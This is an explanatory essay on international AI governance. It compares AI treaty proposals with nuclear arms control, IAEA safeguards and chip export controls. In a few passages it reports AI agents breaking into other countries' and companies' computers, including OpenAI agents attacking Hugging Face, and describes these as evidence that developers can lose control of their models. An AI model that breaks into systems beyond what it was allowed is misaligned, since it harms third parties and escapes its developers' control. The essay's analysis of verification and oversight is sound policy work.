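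In November the leaders of the three countries held their first joint meeting and pledged to discuss reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026). This pledge to talk is much weaker than the limit that had expired nine months earlier. States without powerful AI would have good reason to want any promise from the leading countries to include specific numbers and a date.

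### Who would give up what in an AI treaty

Several proposals apply the nuclear bargain to AI. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a regime modelled on the NPT in which only states with good enough domestic regulation could have powerful chips, according to Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of LaRoche and Panda's essay. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) adds a version of Article IV. Under this proposal, members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits widely, and keep outsiders from undercutting them.

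In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager call their proposal "NPT+" because it combines nonproliferation with rules on how states may use the technology.

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wants an international ban on developing superintelligence. In an essay for Persuasion, he suggests that the United States first ban it at home and then seek an agreement with other countries. Countries in the agreement would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside it who tried to build superintelligence.

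| Proposal | Who gives up what | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | States with weak AI regulation go without powerful chips | States that already have chips and regulators |
| O'Keefe | Members accept safety rules and share benefits, and outsiders lose access to chips | States that would otherwise get little from AI |
| Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager | States without the most advanced AI forgo it, and those with it limit how they use it | States with a lead, and anyone the rules on use protect |
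| Miotti | Every state forgoes superintelligence, with the leaders losing the most | Everyone if it would escape control, and the states behind in the race in any case |

Like the NPT, the first three proposals ask the most of states that are behind. But the NPT asked most of its members to give up a weapon they didn't want, and left them free to use nuclear power. A country that went without powerful chips would lose something useful to its hospitals and factories as well as its army, so it would want more in return. O'Keefe at least offers it something in return. Belfield's rule, as Digi24 describes it, has one advantage over the NPT, which is that a country could qualify by improving its laws. The NPT counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it tested a bomb before 1967, so no other country can now qualify.

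Miotti's ban on superintelligence is more like the Baruch Plan, because the strongest states would give up the most. It avoids the plan's problem of who disarms first, since nobody has a superintelligence to hand over. But each side would still worry that the other was training one in secret.

Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building a technology that could overpower every government. In the model above, a government that believed this would put a low value on being the only one with superintelligence, and good inspections might be enough to make it hold back. A government that expected to control its own superintelligence would value it highly, as Stalin valued the bomb. The United States currently looks more like this second kind of government, since President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". The sanctions Miotti suggests might deter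 a small country, but no coalition could easily impose them on the United States or China.

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon argues that highly capable AI won't end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. If so, a nuclear-armed country that lost the AI race could still deter an attack, and would risk less by agreeing to stop. A country without nuclear weapons would not have that protection. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long, ambiguous period before such AI arrives, when rivals can misjudge each other. A ban would lengthen that period, which would add to the danger unless inspections reduced the ambiguity.

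### Objections to the nuclear model

LaRoche and Panda point out that states built the bomb and still control it, while private companies build AI for profit. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, add that frontier laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules. Backovsky and Bryson note that the IAEA already audits private installations as well as public ones. It can do so because the state signs the treaty and then makes its companies comply. Private ownership is therefore an obstacle mainly in countries with weak AI laws, including the United States at the federal level. LaRoche and Panda (2026) draw a similar conclusion in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, where they call governing AI at home the more urgent task.

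Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, that the main problem is that AI is general-purpose software. Bombs, by contrast, need rare materials that leave measurable traces. Backovsky and Bryson reply that the IAEA also deals with nuclear technology in medicine, farming and law enforcement, and that AI too needs physical chips and electricity.

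Their reply works for training but not for published weights. Robichaud also points out that people broadly agree on what a safe reactor is but not on what safe AI is, and that a civilian system its makers can't control might be as dangerous as a military one.

In June 2023, Afina and Lewis also wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima had shown everyone what a bomb could do. This year's break-ins by AI agents are evidence that developers can lose control of their models, but the break-ins have killed nobody. LaRoche and Panda doubt that such incidents can sustain political pressure for long, because most people never encounter them. They add that waiting for a disaster would be too dangerous. The world waited 12 years after 1945 for a nuclear agency, and Backovsky and Bryson agree that this would be too long to wait for an AI agency.

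The last objection is inequality. Indian officials called the NPT "nuclear apartheid", and India built its bomb outside the treaty. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Limiting powerful chips to approved countries would invite the same resentment, with more reason, because chips are useful to everyone.

Afina and Lewis would prefer a body like the UN's climate panel, which assesses evidence for governments. Such a panel would treat all countries more equally, but it could not inspect anyone. It might still be a useful first step. Backovsky and Bryson recall that the Reagan administration rejected a climate panel in 1985 and accepted one three years later. They want an AI agency that could also inspect, with a secretariat independent enough to contradict its most powerful member. The head of the IAEA did this in 2003, when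 he told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq.

### The American–Chinese dialogue, from hotline to treaty

The United States and China began much more modestly on AI in September 2026. After Xi visited the White House, the American side announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. China's account mentioned further dialogue and keeping AI under human control.

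In War on the Rocks, Lonergan classifies these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary arrangements that make rivals less likely to misread each other. They do not limit anyone's AI, and neither side can check or enforce them. She distinguishes them from arms control, which restricts what states may have or do and usually lets each side verify that the other complies.

Each level has Cold War examples. The simplest is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It was only a way to send messages, but the Americans used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misunderstandings.

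A 1971 agreement went further and required each side to tell the other immediately if one of its nuclear weapons might explode by accident or without authorisation. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 added rules for how warships should behave. Treaties that limit the weapons themselves are stronger still. Panda (2026) points out in *Trust, but P(verify)* that one of the strictest, on intermediate-range missiles, allowed very intrusive inspections.

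The incident channel is like the 1963 hotline in that neither side has to use it. To match the 1971 agreement, the two governments would have to list the incidents they must report. An obvious one to include would be an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers. Without a report, the break-in could look like a deliberate attack, and the government whose company ran the agent would be best placed to explain it.

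The two countries' shared interest seems real. Lonergan writes that a false, AI-generated intelligence report nearly "started a war" between them during the Iran operation this spring.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to include swapping methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This also has a precedent. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Klyman and Piliero recall that Americans and Soviets shared expertise on preventing unauthorised access to nuclear weapons, and suggest rivals do the same with AI safety technology. Better tests would help both countries even if they never agreed on anything else, though a rival could also learn from a test for dangerous capabilities which ones to aim for.

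Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

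This goes further than a hotline because it would limit what each army may do. It is weaker in form, though, since no written statement from the talks contains it, according to the American broadcaster VOA. In the Chinese account quoted by Rediff, Xi speaks only in general terms about keeping AI under human control. The two governments made a narrower promise in 2024, about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither has said what counts as a "major" action, and inspectors would struggle to tell whether a person had weighed a decision or merely approved what a computer recommended.

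An AI treaty still looks distant. Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI during his visit to Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Trump's government restricted remote access to advanced chips three days before he met Xi, and that China objected. Panda thinks politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and expects the same for AI.

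Lonergan warns that voluntary measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under a European agreement. She also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. But she points out that they can provide early warning, because a government notices when its rival stops following them. The incident channel could give such warning only if both sides used it often enough for silence to be unusual. They could start by reporting minor break-ins, which would do little harm to admit and would give them practice before a serious one.

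## Counting nuclear material and counting chips

A treaty that limits what states may possess needs a way to check their holdings. The IAEA checks holdings of nuclear material largely by bookkeeping, and several proposals for AI would do the same with advanced chips.

### How safeguards work

At the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA. Under the usual agreement, a state first declares how much nuclear material it has and where, using records that plant operators must keep. It also submits the design of each plant.

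A declaration helps inspectors even if it is false, because a state that must report every site has to tell a more detailed lie, which is easier to disprove (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Syria, for example, told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms. But according to the shipping papers, the barite was for filtering acid, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA thinks was very likely a secret reactor.

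Inspectors then measure the material by counting and weighing containers, using radiation detectors, and sending samples to laboratories. They also compare the plant with its declared design, so they know where someone could remove material unseen.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again. If the seal on a container is intact and the camera shows that nobody touched it, the last measurement still holds. The seals are hard to copy, and inspectors also protect the cameras against tampering.

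Inspectors come back regularly, sometimes at short notice, and randomly choose which items to check, so an operator can't predict which containers will be inspected. Finally, analysts compare the state's reports with the inspectors' results, satellite images and other information, and decide whether anything suggests that material has gone missing.

In 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 field checks, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency has about 2,500 employees, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026). In the early 2020s only around 280 of its employees were inspectors, and it spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards.

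### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors need to know how large a loss of nuclear material matters. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming the state had prepared everything else beforehand.

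Those times explain the IAEA's timeliness goals, which set how soon inspectors should detect a loss. The goals in the last column come from *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005).

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
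| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg, or about two fuel assemblies | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA may allow itself more time in states where it has found no sign of secret nuclear work. In July 2025, after losing access to Iran's bombed sites, it reminded Iran of the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium (IAEA (2025)).

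### A balance with an error in it

To find out whether a plant has lost anything, inspectors draw up a balance for a fixed period, usually a year:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the operator finds only 570 kg, 30 kg is unaccounted for, which is nearly four significant quantities.

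At an ordinary power reactor, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should be zero, because the material is inside fuel assemblies that people can count. At a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium, the difference is almost never zero, because some plutonium sticks to the pipes, some ends up in the waste, and no instrument is exact. The IAEA's glossary lists an expected error of 1% for such a plant.

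If the plant handles 8,000 kg a year, the standard error is 80 kg. Inspectors who want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm must ignore any shortfall smaller than 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. A real loss must exceed that threshold by another 1.645 standard errors to have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. The smallest loss they would reliably detect is therefore about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities.

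Removing a single significant quantity (8 kg) from this balance would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. Marvin Miller of MIT published a similar estimate for Japan's Rokkasho plant in 1990 and got 246 kg.

Lowering the alarm threshold would catch smaller losses but cause more false alarms. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, warn that operators who get too many false alarms start to ignore alarms or even switch off the detectors.

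In theory, drawing up the balance more often would allow smaller losses to be detected. In one week the plant would handle about 154 kg of plutonium, and 3.3 times 1% of that is about 5 kg, less than a significant quantity. But Kuperman and colleagues note that emptying and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so a plant that did this weekly would have no time left to operate. Operators can instead estimate the plutonium in the pipes while the plant runs, but this is less accurate.

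Discrepancies in plutonium accounts have taken years to resolve. By 1994, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a fuel factory in Tokaimura, Japan. Powder had probably stuck in the equipment, but the IAEA could not rule out that at least 8 kg had gone elsewhere. It wanted the operator to cut open the sealed cabinets and measure what was inside. Lyman recounts that the operator resisted until a campaign group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and by November 1996 it had reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kg.

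At Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium into the building. Several safety instruments were faulty, and the accounting staff were the first to notice something wrong, in March 2005, after the pipe had been leaking for eight months. They did detect the loss of more than 20 significant quantities, but the goal for separated plutonium is to detect the loss of one within a month.

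Seals and cameras make theft harder. Even if the loss of 8 kg fell within the measurement error, a thief would still have to get the material past a camera or out of a sealed tank. Kuperman and colleagues consider these measures useful but no substitute for better accounting, because a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps to watch.

Companies also have secrets to protect. In 2004 inspectors at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant found much of it behind walls and coverings, which Brazil said protected its technology. The two sides agreed on terms for a visit later that year. AI companies would probably raise the same objection, since a rival could learn a lot from watching a training run.

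### What Iraq hid

Even a perfect balance covers only the material that a state has declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without finding anything missing. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to search the whole country. They discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme, partly housed in buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had not entered. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph lorries removing enrichment equipment from another site.

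Iraq's programme led governments to strengthen the system. The IAEA began a reform programme in 1993, and its board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must report more, including its uranium mines and some of its trade in nuclear equipment. Inspectors can also ask to visit almost any location in the country, usually with a day's notice. They can wipe surfaces there with a cloth and test the cloth for particles of nuclear material, which are very hard to clean away. In August 2003, inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at an electrical plant in Iran.

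The protocol is voluntary. About 140 states have one in force, but Iran stopped applying its own in 2021. To encourage states to accept the protocol, the IAEA offers lighter inspections at declared sites once it has concluded that a state has no secret ones. Kuperman and colleagues criticise this offer because it depends on the IAEA being able to find every secret plant. According to Lyman, the agency's own head of safeguards had conceded that the protocol could not guarantee that it would.

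Baker finds that the system has had no known major failure in states with an Additional Protocol, whereas the older system repeatedly missed secret sites. The comparison is encouraging, but only a handful of states are known to have attempted serious violations. States that accept the protocol may also be the ones with least to hide.

### Detection without punishment

The IAEA can report a violation, as it did with Iran, but can't punish one. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) finds much the same weakness in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), although the OPCW can start an inspection within 12 hours of giving notice.

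In 2021, after the OPCW found that Syria had violated the ban on chemical weapons, its members suspended some of Syria's rights. Tougher measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia has a veto and supported Syria. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions, but when Wasil wrote, the OPCW had not opened an official investigation.

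Wasil still wants international inspection for AI, because a trusted body can establish facts that rival governments would otherwise dispute. He also thinks that, to succeed, an AI agreement would need to last only until researchers, perhaps in a joint international laboratory, had learned how to build very advanced AI safely, which might take 10, 30 or 50 years. That is a more modest goal than the NPT's, but even ten years is a long time for an AI agreement to last, given that the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three.

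### Chips as the thing to count

Advanced chips are the obvious thing to count when governing AI. Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count chips, and suppliers can refuse to sell them. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

Chips emit no radiation, as Sastry and colleagues also note, and this matters most when inspectors are looking for a secret site. A hidden enrichment plant leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, but a data centre leaves no such trace after someone removes the chips. Inspectors would have to rely on other evidence, such as purchase records, informants' reports and electricity use. If each chip and its cooling needed 1.4 kilowatts, 10,000 chips would need 14 megawatts. An electricity company would notice that much demand,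 but could mistake the site for a factory.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they are separate objects that can be counted. As with fuel assemblies, the recorded and counted totals should match exactly, and a missing chip can't be a measurement error. Testing a small random sample can also reveal whether chips have been swapped for dummies. A state might declare a million chips after secretly replacing 1% of them. An inspector who tested 300 chips, chosen at random from the whole stock, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. If only 0.1% were dummies, the inspector would need to test about 3,000 for the same chance.

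*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), combines several ways of tracking and limiting chips. Most of them come from earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They fall into three groups:

- **Registries.** A global register would record chips and their owners. Sellers would have to check who their customers are, and each transfer would leave a record.
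- **Inspection and location checks.** Inspectors would compare the chips in a data centre with the register. Between visits, a chip could answer a signal from a server at a known place. If the reply took 10 milliseconds, the chip could be no more than 1,500 km away, because the signal can't travel faster than light.
- **Limits in the hardware.** A chip could stop after a set number of operations, need a fresh licence to keep working, connect only to a fixed group of other chips, or run only approved models.

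Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of this is not ready to use, especially the hardware changes. A register would be simpler, but it would have to start with the chips already in use, and some owners might not report theirs.

A Cold War arrangement could be adapted to count new chips as they leave the factory. The United States and the Soviet Union each stationed 30 monitors outside certain missile factories in the other's territory. According to Baker, the monitors checked everything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile, without entering the factory. Monitors at a chip factory would have to open small boxes as well, because thousands of chips fit in a lorry.

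Counting chips shows only how much computing power a state has. To check what a chip has been doing, Baker looks to a design that Yonadav Shavit published in 2023. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and an inspector could rerun small parts of it to see whether they produced the saved fingerprints. If the developer had secretly trained another model, some fingerprints would not match the record. The inspector would need a secure place to rerun the training, so that the weights and training data did not leak.

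### When 1% of the chips go missing

If the register covers a million chips and 1% of them disappear, 10,000 are missing. If each missing chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they perform 4 × 10^18 a second. Outside researchers have estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The missing chips would perform that much computation in five million seconds, or about 58 days.

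A model trained with that much compute and 2023 methods would no longer be near the frontier, though newer methods would make it considerably better. The same chips would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

Inspectors who visited once a year could easily arrive after the run had finished. A one-month detection goal, like the one for separated plutonium, would give them a chance to notice, about halfway through the run, that chips were missing. They would then have another month to locate them.

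A significant quantity of chips is harder to define than a significant quantity of plutonium. A bomb requires a minimum amount of plutonium, whereas half as many chips can finish the same training run in twice the time. About 1,600 chips could reach 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, and 19,000 could do it in a month. Better algorithms would reduce both numbers every year, so an inspectorate would have to keep revising its definition.

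The type of limit matters for the same reason. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two limits that regulators have considered, one for clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second and one for training runs of 10^25 FLOP. If each missing chip had a theoretical top speed of 10^15 operations a second, all 10,000 together would reach only a tenth of the cluster limit, but they would pass the training limit in 29 days.

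### Baker's case for optimism

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, states could make an AI treaty no harder to verify than nuclear treaties. The argument covers only large training runs on specialised chips. Baker considers a difficulty manageable if a nuclear verification system faced a similar or worse one, but states still accepted the system and it worked.

Secrecy meets this standard if engineers can find a way to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. Governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear power facilities are, and the two superpowers even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

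Baker's rough estimates suggest that inspecting data centres would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear material. The IAEA's spending gives some support to this. The agency checked more than 1,300 sites in 2024 (IAEA), so spending of €150 million a year works out at about €115,000 a site. If chips cost $30,000 each, a data centre with 10,000 of them would hold $300 million worth, and an inspection at that price would be a small expense for its owner. The cost of building secure monitoring into every chip is much less certain.

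Baker also recommends starting with a weak system that governments can strengthen later. Nuclear inspection began with research reactors and expanded to every nuclear facility in a state. The superpowers allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, which mattered more to them.

The history supports Baker on what is possible but not on how quickly it can happen. The IAEA got the Additional Protocol only 27 years after the NPT took effect, by which time Iraq had already come close to building a bomb. Baker's conclusion also assumes that developers can't avoid the rules by using large numbers of ordinary chips, and that someone will finish developing the secure hardware. Inspections of data centres could start sooner, because serial numbers, seals and cameras already exist.

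Baker conceded in 2023 that governments would accept less intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a low priority for them. They have since given it more attention, but the American–Chinese dialogue doesn't yet include inspections.

### What a perfect count would miss

Inspectors could account for every chip and still miss a stolen model. A theft of 8 kg of plutonium leaves the plant 8 kg short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The thief would need chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

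A count also can't show whether people are using chips safely. An inspector who visited while OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face could have found every chip in its declared place. Saved fingerprints could have shown which model the chips were running, but not that the agents were breaking into another company.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) traces this problem to the lack of a comparable measurement for AI. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against an objective standard. For example, a sample from an enrichment plant shows how enriched the uranium is, and the level needed for a bomb is well known. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but their methods don't yet give evidence of danger that experts would generally accept.

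Chips that run only approved models would narrow the gap, because a stolen or altered model would not run on them. But an agency would have to approve each model, and to do so it would need the kind of safety case that developers can't yet write. The agency would also have to replace or modify the chips already in use, since a thief could run a stolen model on any unrestricted chip.

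## Restricting the supply of materials, chips and models

Inspectors can count only what a government allows, but a supplier can refuse a sale without the buyer's consent. Export controls therefore also work against states that never signed a treaty. They depend on agreement among the sellers, which is easier to get when there are few of them.

### The parts of an export control

An exporting government starts with a list of the goods it controls. In nuclear trade, this is called a trigger list because selling an item on it, such as a reactor, triggers a requirement that the buyer accept safeguards. A separate list covers dual-use goods, such as precise machine tools, which ordinary factories also buy.

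To sell a listed item, a company applies for a licence and states who will use the item and for what. Officials check the buyer, may attach conditions, and sometimes visit later to see whether the item is where the buyer said it would be.

A catch-all rule covers goods that are not on any control list. The seller needs a licence if it knows, or if the government has told it, that the buyer wants the goods for a weapons programme. Honest companies can check the lists to see which goods are controlled, but buyers for a weapons programme can also read them and order something just outside the definition. A catch-all rule closes that gap only if sellers ask what the goods are for, and a seller who suspects they are for weapons has a reason not to ask, because knowing would mean it needs a licence.

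### India's test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

Some NPT members were already drafting a trigger list, but France sold nuclear technology and had not joined the treaty. Seven suppliers therefore began meeting separately in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. Under the guidelines they published in 1978, buyers of listed items had to accept safeguards and promise not to make nuclear explosives, and suppliers would show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

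This became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has grown to 48 members. They agree on guidelines by consensus, without a binding treaty, and each member enforces them through its own laws.

The group usually tightened its rules after someone had evaded them. Iraq bought many dual-use goods in the 1980s, and the group adopted a dual-use list in 1992. Its members also agreed that year to sell reactors and fuel only to states with safeguards on all their nuclear material. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the group exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, from that requirement. This allowed India to import reactors while keeping its nuclear weapons.

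### How Khan got round it

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that made the parts.

Export lists at the time covered whole centrifuges better than their components, so Pakistan bought components. European companies sold it valves, vacuum equipment and electrical inverters, often legally. Britain restricted the inverters in 1978, after a first batch had left the country.

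Khan later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His middlemen had parts made where controls were weak, including at a factory in Malaysia, which was outside the suppliers' group. Western intelligence agencies tracked a shipment of those parts bound for Libya, and in October 2003 the authorities diverted the ship to Italy. Libya gave up its programme two months later. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to have export controls, and the suppliers' group added a catch-all rule to its guidelines.

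### Delay or prevention

According to the political scientist Jacques Hymans's *Botching the Bomb* (2012), all seven nuclear weapons projects that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, and those took about 17 years.

Export controls tightened over the same period, so they could explain the extra ten years. But Hymans mainly blames bad management, especially by rulers who interfered with their scientists. The dates alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations, because most of the later projects were in a different kind of state.

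Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) provides better evidence that supply matters. He found that states that received sensitive nuclear assistance, such as help with enrichment or reprocessing, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. But a state determined to get a bomb may also try harder to find help, which would make the help look more important than it was.

R. Scott Kemp argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that controls on equipment cannot reliably stop a state that wants to enrich uranium. He showed that small teams in several countries had built simple centrifuges without much foreign help.

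Supplier controls probably delayed some nuclear weapons programmes but rarely ended one on their own. A delay of years was still useful because it left time for governments to change, as they did in Argentina and Brazil, or for allies to apply pressure. Controls on AI would have to produce results in a much shorter time.

### American chip rules in December 2026

The chip supply chain is concentrated enough to make supplier controls possible. In their AI Frontiers essay, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn note that one Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company. The United States also claims jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so it can restrict shipments of them from Taiwan to Malaysia, for example.

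American controls on advanced chips for China date from October 2022. The Commerce Department issued the latest rule in November, effective 19 November 2026. This table draws on Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

| Where the chips are going | Is a licence necessary? |
|---|---|
| China and other countries that earlier rules restricted | Yes |
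| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, with an exception for certain companies with US headquarters |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless only preapproved organisations are involved |
| A data centre anywhere that gives companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power | Yes |

The last row covers renting. A Chinese company that can't import a chip can use one in Malaysia over the internet. The set amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. At the 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip assumed earlier, they would need more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the limit is low compared with what frontier training requires. An operator can't avoid it by dividing the chips among several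 linked sites.

The rule also requires sellers to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't supply enough, the law presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use.

### Licences for H200s

Controls also depend on the supplying government wanting to refuse sales. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. This arrangement gives the government a financial reason to approve sales.

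Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, Tencent's share could reach 10^26 FLOP in 19 days. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. But in October a blacklisted Chinese university with close military ties bought some, according to a Reuters report cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*.

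The buyers also had a chance to influence the terms. Nvidia's top lawyer told a congressional committee that the department had shown Nvidia its proposed licence conditions, according to the committee's summary. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for comments, and the lawyer passed their position on to officials. It isn't clear whether the department changed the conditions as a result.

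### The Megaspeed allegations

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. American officials began investigating in 2024 whether it was also diverting chips to China. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list in June 2025, and the Commerce Department blacklisted it 17 months later, on 23 November 2026 (Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*).

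The department's notice cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. The Justice Department has an open criminal investigation but has not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

There is now little dispute that some chips have been diverted. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, who was present, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepted under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

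Renting hardware resembles Khan's purchase of components because in both cases the buyer found something useful that the controls did not clearly cover. The Commerce Department now claims that its older rules already covered data centres used mainly by Chinese companies. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster call some of the department's claims about past deals contestable.

### The year-end defence bill

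The case became a political scandal when Huang admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China, which China denies. It strengthened an effort, under way since July, to put chip controls into the annual defence bill. Three proposals would do different things:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block chip licences for countries such as China, much as it can block arms sales. A revised text, which Lau and colleagues describe, would also stop Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, with no end date.
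- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to report their location.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to stop servicing China's chipmaking machines.

All three were still pending on 3 December. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures under discussion would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

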